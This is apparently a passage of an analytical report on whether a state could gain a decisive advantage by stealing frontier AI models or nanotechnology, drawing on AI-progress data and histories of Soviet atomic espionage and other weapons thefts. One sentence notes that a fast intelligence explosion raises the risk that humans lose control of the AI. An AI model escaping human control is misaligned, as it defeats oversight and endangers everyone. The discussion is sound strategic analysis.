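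Engelbart's failure is good evidence that better tools won't give a small team a decisive lead, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can do the research itself. Thousands of copies of an AI researcher might supply the small insights that Engelbart's team couldn't. Hanson's point about leaks holds up better, and it applies directly to theft, although a spy gives the information to one rival, not the whole field.

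### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a state or company could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden leap in AI. He accepts the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to a hundred times faster. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, a single country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. One of his examples is that ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough at the higher speeds.

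Kokotajlo argues that a project can get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone's published discoveries and keep its own secret. Suppose the world publishes 100 discoveries a year, the leading project makes 12 and its closest rival makes 10, and both projects keep theirs secret. After five years the leader can use 560 discoveries, only 60 of them its own, and the rival can use 550.

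With these invented numbers, though, it is ahead by less than 2%. Hoarding can keep a project in front, but a large gap requires discoveries to speed up further discovery, which Kokotajlo says they would. He also equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, assuming progress is ten to a hundred times faster. The correct range is 5 to 50 years, so the error favours his case. A six-month lead would match his thirty-year standard only if progress were at least sixty times faster. He puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in Christiano's world at 30% or more, and says he is not very confident.

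Kokotajlo's main claim about theft is that spying would speed up less than research. Spies would still have to recruit people inside human institutions, so if research went fifty times faster, far more of it would get done between thefts. He concedes that Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise, but he thinks an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy.

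Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead of twenty to thirty years can be. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. If progress were ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would equal twenty or thirty years at the old pace, but a lead of six months would equal only five. His claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore requires even faster progress, and he makes it only for a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far better.

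Even then, the AI's designs have to become working weapons. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an article in which JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that predictions of AI-built nanotechnology and other futuristic inventions often rest entirely on AI getting more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the inventions are to build. The same complaint applies to some of the weapons Aschenbrenner describes, such as impenetrable missile defences.

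Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would ever be decisive. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, they suggest, the leader may need to be at level 30 while its rival is still at level 15, whereas people who favour racing seem to expect that at some point a one-level lead will be enough to dominate. Theft makes a fifteen-level lead hard to get, they argue, because a competitor that can use and improve a stolen model may always be able to catch up by stealing the weights. In 2025 they wrote that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means being able to stop the best-resourced states.

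Theft is less effective at keeping a lead short when progress is fast, because a stolen model loses value sooner. Suppose a thief takes two months to steal a model and get it running. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's newest model will by then be only about 1.4 times as capable as the stolen one. If capability doubles every two weeks, it will be about 20 times as capable. Theft therefore does most to keep leads short when progress is gradual, which is when a short lead is least dangerous. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a thief would need almost continuous access to keep up.

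Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a fast intelligence explosion also makes it more likely that humans lose control of the AI, in which case no state has the advantage. That risk is a good reason not to start one, but it doesn't help the states that are behind if the leader happens to keep control.

### How long leads last now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, Epoch AI put the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. With a four-month doubling time, a seven-week lead is an advantage of about 1.3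 to 1.

But a model that loses the top place may lose it to another model from the same country. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This lead is more relevant to a contest between states. Experts who agree on its length could still disagree about how much it matters, because that depends on how fast capability grows. A seven-month lead would give the leader about 3.4 times the capability of its rival if capability doubles every four months, and nearly 40,000 times if it doubles every two weeks.

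A state can also get fairly close to the best AI without stealing anything. Since January 2026, the best models with published weights have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Stealing the newest closed model would save a state those four months. If capability doubles every four months, the stolen model would be twice as capable as the best published one, which is useful but hardly decisive.

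*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that advantages in AI fade much faster than people who talk of an arms race assume. One reason it gives is that the cost of running a model fell about 280-fold in just under two years, from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in late 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. This makes it cheaper for followers to reach the leader's old level, but the leader's costs fall too, so the lead does not necessarily shrink.

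This evidence comes mainly from models that companies have released. Kokotajlo predicted that the leading developers would eventually "go quiet" and keep their advances to themselves. A leader that did this could fall in the public rankings while its real lead grew.

### Does AI research feed itself yet?

AI developers already use their models to build the next ones. At Anthropic, people once wrote all the code, then chatbots supplied short snippets, and now agents write and edit whole files, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that Anthropic's model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues report that each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of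 2026 as in 2024.

More code does not necessarily mean more research. In its documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated the productivity gain at about fourfold. A survey of technical workers by METR, which measures AI capabilities, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are all self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues find their sizes hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear.

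To judge whether such gains are enough, they estimate how strong the loop from better AI to faster research would have to be. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1% more effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency.
2. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 0.065 points.
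3. For the process to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to make research at least 1% more productive, which works out at about 15% for each full point.

They roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at 9% per point. That is about three-fifths of the threshold, so AI progress does not yet seem to be accelerating on its own. They also find that the gain per point has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

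This conclusion could easily be reversed. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list but do not use has efficiency growing tenfold each year. If nothing else changes, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than before, each unit of effort may be achieving less than the calculation assumes. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

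An acceleration could also begin and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them cheaper. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves. Progress could also stall if research runs short of data, human judgement, or chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

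AI agents may so far be making the easiest improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to robots that help with a harvest but can reach only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested a similar idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and the later ones took people roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to spend, but they made only small contributions.

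A spurt could still matter to a rival state if it lasted long enough. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, a four-month lead grew from a 2-to-1 advantage to a 9-to-1 advantage in less than four months. The military value of such a lead is less clear, because Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could get rapidly better at optimising code without getting much better at designing a missile, let alone building one.

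Rivals might also misjudge when the acceleration had started. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder, and expresses the result as a single number, like the reproduction number of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below 1. A state that planned to steal the technology only once the leader was visibly pulling away could therefore act too late, or could mistake an ordinary run of good results for the start of an intelligence explosion.

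## What did earlier thefts of weapons technology change?

The Soviet Union learned early that an atomic bomb was possible but was slow to act. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British government report which concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb and that building one would take two or three years. Moscow did nothing. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The historian David Holloway describes this in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Stalin did not make the bomb his top priority until two weeks after Hiroshima.

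In 1949, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb copied from a stolen American design. Stealing that design was probably the most important theft of weapons technology in history. It ended the American nuclear monopoly, which had not made the United States dominant, but it did not make the Soviet Union dominant either.

### What the atomic spies took

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in 1944 as part of the British delegation. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he later signed a confession to passing its weapon designs to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, offered to spy for the Soviets in 1944, at age 19. *Oscar Seborer*, a historical paper from Los Alamos, also names David Greenglass, who handed over part of the bomb's trigger. Altogether, spies in the American project passed on about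 10,000 pages of technical material.

The most valuable pages concerned plutonium. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium into another to form a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. This method is too slow for plutonium, which gives off stray neutrons that start the reaction early and blow the bomb apart before much of the plutonium has reacted. Fuchs told the Soviets about this problem, which Holloway says was completely new to them because they had no plutonium to experiment on.

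The American solution was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the plutonium needed to a quarter. Fuchs and Hall each supplied the design. Having two sources mattered to people who feared that the Americans had planted false information and expected Beria to punish them if the bomb failed.

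The first Soviet bomb followed this design, though Holloway thinks it was probably not an exact copy, because reproducing every detail would have cost more. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told him his team copied the design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. American scientists who analysed the fallout concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a layer of natural uranium, according to *Creating the Cold War*, a chapter in a history of the American weapons complex. The Nagasaki bomb had the same arrangement.

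Espionage helped much less with the hydrogen bomb, because the United States did not yet have a workable design to steal. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American concept from two years earlier. The Soviet leadership set up two groups of physicists and gave the stolen concept to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, in the other group, thought of a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The stolen concept never became a weapon in either country.

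### What Moscow still had to find

Soviet physicists could use the stolen material because they already understood the subject. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, using a method that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain.

Secrecy made the material harder to use. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book of the same name, he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let the physicists redo the work themselves, and many of them came to admire his intuition.

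The work also required an enormous workforce, which no spy could have supplied. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were on the project in 1951. About half were mining or looking for uranium, and roughly 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

A shortage of uranium also limited the Soviet program. In The New York Review of Books, Peierls wrote that a graphite reactor like the one Enrico Fermi built in Chicago in 1942 would have needed much more uranium than the Soviets could obtain at the time. In August 1945 they still did not know where they would get it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, tried to keep it from them. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become Soviet territory, and American bombers hit a uranium plant north of Berlin.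 In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium.

The Soviets seized what he had missed. Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first Soviet experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found large uranium deposits in the mountains of their occupation zone in Germany. They also took about 200 German specialists. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, became a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors, and received the highest Soviet honour after the 1949 test.

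The stolen implosion design also helped with the shortage of material, because it let the Soviets build a bomb from plutonium, the first material they had. Soviet enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so a simple uranium bomb was impossible before then. The reactors produced plutonium sooner, despite a long shutdown, but a plutonium bomb required implosion.

### How much time did the spies save?

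Carnegie Quarterly reports that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from its spies. This means the spies saved two or three years. For comparison, the looted uranium oxide saved Kurchatov a year at one stage of the work.

In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, the historian Michael Gordin questions whether the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so thoroughly that they might have finished just as early by working things out for themselves. But Gordin accepts that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so the spies probably saved some time.

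Some of the American information the Soviets used was public. Days after Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of its atomic bomb project. The report left out the most sensitive details, but Soviet engineers used it as a textbook and a checklist of problems to solve.

The 1949 Soviet test surprised Americans by coming so early, but Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. A government that has just stolen a design may be as overconfident as he was about how soon it can build a working version.

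### Why the American monopoly settled so little

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total explosive power, megatons |
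|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.8 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 |

About a month after Nagasaki, planners in the American air forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. The stockpile did not pass the lower figure until 1949, the year the American monopoly ended. Even the small early stockpile figures overstate how many bombs were ready to use. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had the parts for only seven bombs, and nobody had fully assembled any of them.

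The bombs would also have been difficult to deliver. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the first delivery system as a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb. This propeller aircraft needed a base within range and would have had to fly a long way over defended territory. The United States had 13 bombs, so losing one loaded aircraft would have reduced its arsenal by 8%.

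Fuchs further weakened the American position by telling Moscow how few bombs there were, which gave Stalin good reason to think he could resist pressure. Stalin expected the Americans to threaten him with the bomb, and believed that if he gave way once, they would keep threatening him. So he took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe while his scientists worked on a Soviet bomb. Some Western officials hoped to use the American bomb as a "master card" in negotiations, but they never decided how.

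The Soviet Union could also threaten Western Europe without an atomic bomb. *Creating the Cold War* puts NATO's strength in 1950 at 12 divisions, against an estimated 175 Soviet divisions. Bombing Soviet cities would not necessarily have stopped those divisions from advancing.

The Berlin blockade tested how much power the United States gained from being the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union blockaded the western half of the city on 24 June 1948, fourteen months before it had a bomb of its own. The United States and its allies flew in supplies. Washington also sent B-29s to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without driving the Western powers out.

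The American atomic monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade, but it may have limited what Stalin was willing to do. His forces did not shoot down the transport planes, for example. Holloway thinks Stalin was willing to raise tension but wanted to avoid war. An atomic threat was believable as an answer to an invasion of Western Europe, but much less so as a way to make Stalin give up territory his army already held.

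Holloway describes a later study at Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, which used official American figures. It concluded that the thousand or so fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union, but that the thermonuclear arsenal of 1957 could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. If the Soviets had needed until 1952 to build a bomb, the United States would have had only 841 weapons by then. On this evidence, the spies did not deprive Washington of a decisive advantage, because two or three more years of monopoly would not have given it one, though eight more years might have.

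This is only one study, from a laboratory with its own view of the Cold War, and Stalin might have given in even if defeat was not certain. Still, the numbers in the table do not suggest that he was foolish to hold out.

### What the Soviet bomb changed

The theft broke the American nuclear monopoly, but by Holloway's estimate the Soviet stockpile in 1954 was still only about a tenth the size of the American one. For several years the Soviet Union had provoked its rival with little to defend itself.

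The Soviet Union could not keep its first atomic test secret. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane near Kamchatka collected radioactive dust, and a laboratory in California worked out from the dust's decay that the explosion had happened on 29 August. Truman announced the test three weeks after the flight. In January 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but says the case definitely influenced his next order. Beria asked for draft decrees on a Soviet hydrogen bomb as soon as newspapers reported Truman's decision, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

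The bomb may also have made Stalin bolder. During the American monopoly he refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out, according to the historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev. The Americans intervened anyway. If this account is right, the two or three years saved by the theft contributed to a major war but gave the Soviet Union nothing close to dominance. Stalin had other reasons to change his mind, including the Communist victory in China, so the bomb's contribution is hard to judge.

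### A bomber, a centrifuge and a rocket

A state can also copy a machine it obtains. In 1944 three American B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and Stalin kept them. His engineers took one apart and copied it to build the Tu-4. They had the whole aircraft but not the factories that built it. American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet metal in millimetres, so they had to recalculate the strength and weight of many parts. They also used a Soviet engine.

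The Tu-4 first flew in 1947, and Soviet factories built more than 800. It could carry an atomic bomb, and in 1951 a Tu-4 dropped one in a test. But it could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight, and jet fighters were already making such aircraft obsolete. Losing three of its thousands of B-29s barely affected the United States, but the Tu-4 took away some of the safety it had enjoyed as the only country with long-range bombers of this kind.

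In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving slightly more of the lighter, fissile kind near the centre. Each machine enriches the uranium very little, so a bomb programme needs thousands. In 1975 Khan took home centrifuge designs and, just as usefully, the names of the companies that made the parts.

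Pakistan could not make many of those parts, so it bought them abroad. It did not produce uranium suitable for weapons until the 1980s or test a bomb until 1998. The weapons gave it a deterrent against India, which has a much larger army and had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, but Pakistan did not dominate India or any other state. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so a single theft helped several states.

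Germany's rocket programme is the best-known case of capture. In 1945 the United States took Wernher von Braun, more than a hundred of his colleagues and the parts for about a hundred V-2 rockets. The Soviet Union got much of what remained, and in October 1946 it moved more than 2,000 German specialists in rockets, aircraft and other fields to its own territory. The engineers brought tacit knowledge with them.

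The V-2 rockets that the United States and the Soviet Union captured from Germany could fly only about 200 miles, so both countries still lacked a rocket with useful range. The Soviets launched their own copy in 1948, but they kept most of the German engineers apart from the main design teams and sent them home in the 1950s. Soviet engineers produced the country's first intercontinental missile in 1957. Capture gave both countries a head start over everyone else, but little advantage over each other, because each got a share. The Allies could take the engineers because they had already defeated Germany, so this case offers little evidence about whether a state could win by seizing a rival's experts.

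### Why modern weapons are harder to copy

Scholars of international relations have often assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader paid to invent. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that this advantage has shrunk for weapons, which have grown so complex that copying one no longer saves much time or money, even for a state that has stolen the files.

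Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapons. HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that made older ones obsolete, entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and its Chinese rival, the J-20, in 2017. In 2019 they judged that China was still struggling to equal the American aircraft, despite years of cyber espionage.

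Small errors add up when a state copies a complex machine. Suppose a copier gets each part right 99.9% of the time, and one wrong part ruins the machine. A machine with 100 parts will work about nine times in ten, but one with 10,000 parts will work about once in 22,000 attempts. Engineers find and correct their errors by testing, but this is the slow and expensive work that the copier hoped to avoid. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli write that tiny imperfections can make a modern aircraft fail or leave it open to enemy countermeasures. They add in The Washington Post that a country must build an advanced industrial and scientific base before it can even understand the secrets it has stolen.

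This comparison rests on only two cases, and they differ in more than the complexity of the weapons. Germany was already a leading industrial power with excellent shipyards in 1906, while China was much further behind when it began work on stealth aircraft. Some of China's extra delay may therefore come from its weaker starting point rather than the weapon's complexity.

Robert Farley, a critic whom Gilli and Gilli answer in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), raises a different objection. He argues that China may be behind the United States in stealth but is ahead of every other country, which matters more to Japan or India than whether the J-20 equals the F-22. His argument does not show how much of China's progress came from theft, since China also spent heavily on its own research.

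### What industrial espionage was worth to East Germany

It is hard to tell from a single weapon how much a theft contributed. There is better data for East Germany, because its foreign intelligence service kept records of what its informants in the West sent home. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the flow of this information between 1970 and 1989 with the total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) of each industrial sector in the two Germanies.

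East German sectors that received more stolen information narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany. A one-standard-deviation increase in that information, roughly the difference between a typical amount and a fairly high one, reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022). Overall, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

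That is a large return for a spy service, but East Germany remained far behind West Germany. ITIF (2020), drawing on an earlier version of the study, put West German productivity at 3.6 times the East German level. If both figures are about right, the ratio would have been roughly 4.2 without espionage. Two decades of successful theft therefore closed a small part of the gap, and East Germany ceased to exist a year later.

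Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and sectors whose technology was already close to West Germany's gained most. The atomic spies fit this pattern, since Fuchs's best pages were worth far more than most of the 10,000, and Soviet physicists were good enough to use them. Theft therefore seems to help most when the thief is only slightly behind, because a state that is far behind may lack the expertise to use what it steals. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that Soviet industrial espionage often led to technical dead ends, and that stealing can crowd out a country's own research.

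The estimate is less certain than it looks, because spies may have concentrated on sectors that East Germany was already building up, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. It also measures productivity rather than military power. A stolen radar design could matter a great deal in a war without affecting the productivity figures for electronics.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

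In nearly all of these cases, the thief gained knowledge but still had to spend years building the technology itself. A stolen AI model is already a finished product, so a thief with enough chips could run it without first building an industry of its own. The complexity that defeats people who copy aircraft is not an obstacle either, because a computer can exactly copy a model's weights, which may number in the hundreds of billions, without anyone understanding what they do. A state could therefore probably put a stolen AI system to use faster than the history of stolen weapons suggests.

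Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but the history of uranium may overstate a thief's chances. Groves failed to corner the world's supply because there was much more uranium in the ground than he thought, and the Soviets found it once they looked. A state without advanced chips can't prospect for them. It has to buy them, smuggle them, or build some of the most complicated factories in the world. Building those factories would run into the difficulty that Gilli and Gilli describe, and so would turning the AI's designs into aircraft or missiles.

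For nanotechnology, the comparison depends on what the thief takes. Drawings of a nanofactory would be like the implosion design, valuable only to a state that could already do most of the work of building one. A working nanofactory that could copy itself would be unlike anything stolen in the earlier cases, because the thief would not need hundreds of thousands of workers to use it.

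## Could stolen nanotechnology arm a state beyond its rivals?

K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced many readers to molecular manufacturing, thought the first country to develop it would become the world's dominant power, which he called "the Leading Force". The science writer Ed Regis describes this reasoning in a passage Anissimov quotes on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. Drexler expected the leader to build weapons that no other country could defend against, so he wanted the United States, or at least another democracy, to develop the technology first.

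His claim is about the first country to have the technology, and a state that steals it usually comes second. It could come first if it stole nearly finished plans and completed them before the country it stole from, or if it captured the only working machine. Otherwise it could hope to dominate only the states that still lacked the technology.

### Production without the usual limits

To make more weapons today, a country needs more factories, workers, machine tools and materials, which take years to expand. With molecular manufacturing, the expansion might take days or weeks, because the machines that make the weapons could first make more machines.

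The American naval officer Vandermolen (2006), in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, divides the manufacturing process into three parts. In mechanochemistry, tiny tools called fabricators hold particular molecules and press them together so that they bond in the right place. In exponential manufacturing, fabricators build more fabricators. In convergent assembly, machinery repeatedly joins small parts into larger ones until the product is finished. If the parts double in size at each stage, it takes thirty stages to get from a few atoms to an object a metre across.

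Exponential manufacturing, in which fabricators build more fabricators, would make the process fast enough to be useful. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build it. After fifty doublings there would be about 10¹⁵ fabricators, which together could build it in under a minute.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined microscopic machines that copied themselves, but he later decided that these would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) describes factories the size of a desktop or larger that would turn simple chemicals into finished goods. Drexler writes that a 10-kilogram nanofactory could make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less, and that the main cost would be raw materials, at perhaps a dollar a kilogram. If each nanofactory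 made another every twelve hours, one would become about 16,000 in a week, and together they could then make some 160 tonnes of weapons every twelve hours. Drexler's figures come from technical studies of machines that nobody has built, so real nanofactories could be far slower.

A state with this technology would need much less from other countries. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud expected local production from local materials to replace more and more international trade. He thought most countries had enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. Sanctions would therefore do little to restrain a state that had stolen the technology and got its nanofactories running. That state would not have to be a great industrial power either. Vandermolen quotes the view that a disruptive technology gives little or no advantage to whoever led in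 the previous technology.

### What a thief would have to take

The value of the theft would depend heavily on what the thief took.

| What the thief takes | What it can do with it at once | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for a nanofactory | Check and redirect its own research | The tools to build the first machine |
| A weapon that a nanofactory made | Test it and look for weaknesses | A nanofactory and the weapon's design file |
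| A nanofactory without product designs | Make more nanofactories, if nothing prevents it from copying itself | Weapons worth making |
| A nanofactory with a library of tested designs | Make more nanofactories and then weapons | Only feedstock, energy and forces that can use the weapons |

A state with only the plans would still have to bootstrap the technology. The final machine would need parts that are correct to the atom, and only a machine that can already place atoms could make them. The state would first have to build a cruder machine by other methods, then use it to make a better one, repeating this until it could make the final machine. The plans might not include these earlier steps, which the victim's engineers would remember.

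But a state that already had nanofactories could build a weapon from a stolen design file, provided that it could read the file. China struggled to equal the F-22 partly because a copier has to learn how to manufacture thousands of difficult parts, which a nanofactory would already be able to make. Vandermolen expects an economy based on this technology to resemble the software business, in which a program takes millions of hours to write and almost no time to copy, and to have the same trouble with piracy. Two states with nanofactories might therefore find it very hard to keep ahead of each other in weapons design, because each could start producing the other's newest design soon after stealing it.

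Rivals would learn less from a captured weapon than from its design file. Gubrud expected them to capture and analyse pieces of each other's hardware, but the analysis could be slow. Recording the position of every atom in a gram of carbon at a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years, as long as building it with one fabricator. Analysts could skip repeating parts of the structure, but they would have to work out which irregularities were deliberate. They might also have to break the encryption on the weapon's software.

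A nanofactory might have built-in safeguards against misuse and tampering. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank, proposed a single approved nanofactory design that would be unable to make certain things, such as free-living replicators. As Vandermolen describes the plan, the developers would distribute these machines around the world, starting with the poorest regions. He suggests programming each one to destroy itself if anyone tried to reach its secret parts. He accepts that this would leave many broken nanofactories but says they would be easy to replace.

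Easy replacement would also help the thief. A safe that destroys its contents when drilled protects them well from a thief who has only one, but a thief who can get thousands of identical safes can learn a little from each failure until one opens. A government would not need spies to obtain these machines, because the plan is to give them away.

Controlling the feedstock might work better. Vandermolen considers designing nanofactories to run only on material that contains a special additive, which would give whoever made the additive power over everyone else. He rejects the idea because the feedstock could become at least as valuable as oil, which would defeat the purpose of giving the machines away. A state that mainly wanted to protect its lead would not share this objection. The additive might then protect that lead, as Groves hoped uranium would, for as long as the thief's chemists could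 not make the additive.

### A computer in 1950 and a nanofactory

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a modern computer sent to the Soviet Union in 1950 shows why a working nanofactory is so different from the rest of the list. The first integrated circuit was eight years away. Soviet engineers might have made out some of the processor's parts under an electron microscope, but they had no way to manufacture them. They could have used the computer as an extraordinarily powerful calculator for designing bombs, but they could not have replaced it when it broke.

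If a nanofactory broke, its owner could use another that the first had already made. Yudkowsky imagined the nanofactory arriving with a library of designs, including fusion generators and surveillance bacteria, so the owner would also know what to make.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between thief and victim, because a real thief would live at the same time as its victim and share most of its science and many of its tools. A state that stole an advanced computer today could learn much more from it than the Soviets could have in 1950, but it still could not print another one.

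### Why design would remain slow

Suppose a state steals an unlocked nanofactory but has no library of designs for it. It can multiply the machine in a week or two, but it would have to redesign everything it wanted to make. Engineers designed its existing tanks and missiles for steel, aluminium and conventional explosives, and an early nanofactory might work with only a few kinds of molecules.

New designs contain mistakes that take time to find. Yudkowsky thought Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) was properly cautious except about debugging. By his account, the book assumes that a broken component fails immediately, visibly and without damaging anything else. Programmers know that real systems rarely fail this way. They control every bit in a computer, but it still takes millions of them to make the world's software work. Engineers who controlled every atom might have a similar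 amount of work.

Molecular manufacturing would speed up part of this. Vandermolen points out that a nanofactory would make prototypes the same way it made the final product, so mass production could begin as soon as a prototype worked. Today, a missile might take three years to design and test and two more to build in large numbers. If manufacturing took no time, five years would become three. If cheap prototypes also halved the time for design and testing, the total would be eighteen months. That would be remarkably fast for military procurement, but rivals could still do a lot in that time.

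By the same numbers, a thief that stole tested designs as well as the machine would save the eighteen months. Once anyone can make anything quickly, knowledge of which designs work is the most valuable thing to steal. In the Soviet bomb project, by contrast, the stolen design was the easy part, and most of the work went into obtaining uranium and plutonium.

A million drones built from stolen designs could terrify a neighbour that had never seen them but be much less useful against the country that designed them. Every drone would be the same, so any flaw would affect all of them. The victim's engineers would know the design better than anyone, and might even have left weaknesses in it on purpose.

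Gubrud thought that AI as capable as a human engineer would greatly speed up the development of nanosystems. In his worst case for an arms race, nanotechnology arrives at the same time as such AI or after it. A state that stole nanotechnology and had good AI of its own might then not need the victim's library of designs, because the AI could shorten the design work.

### Gubrud's doubts about a decisive lead

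Gubrud doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead, first of all because a nanofactory costs steeply more the earlier a state tries to build it. The work gets easier as chemistry, microscopes and computers improve, so a state that wants a nanofactory early has to pay for advances it could get cheaply from elsewhere if it waited.

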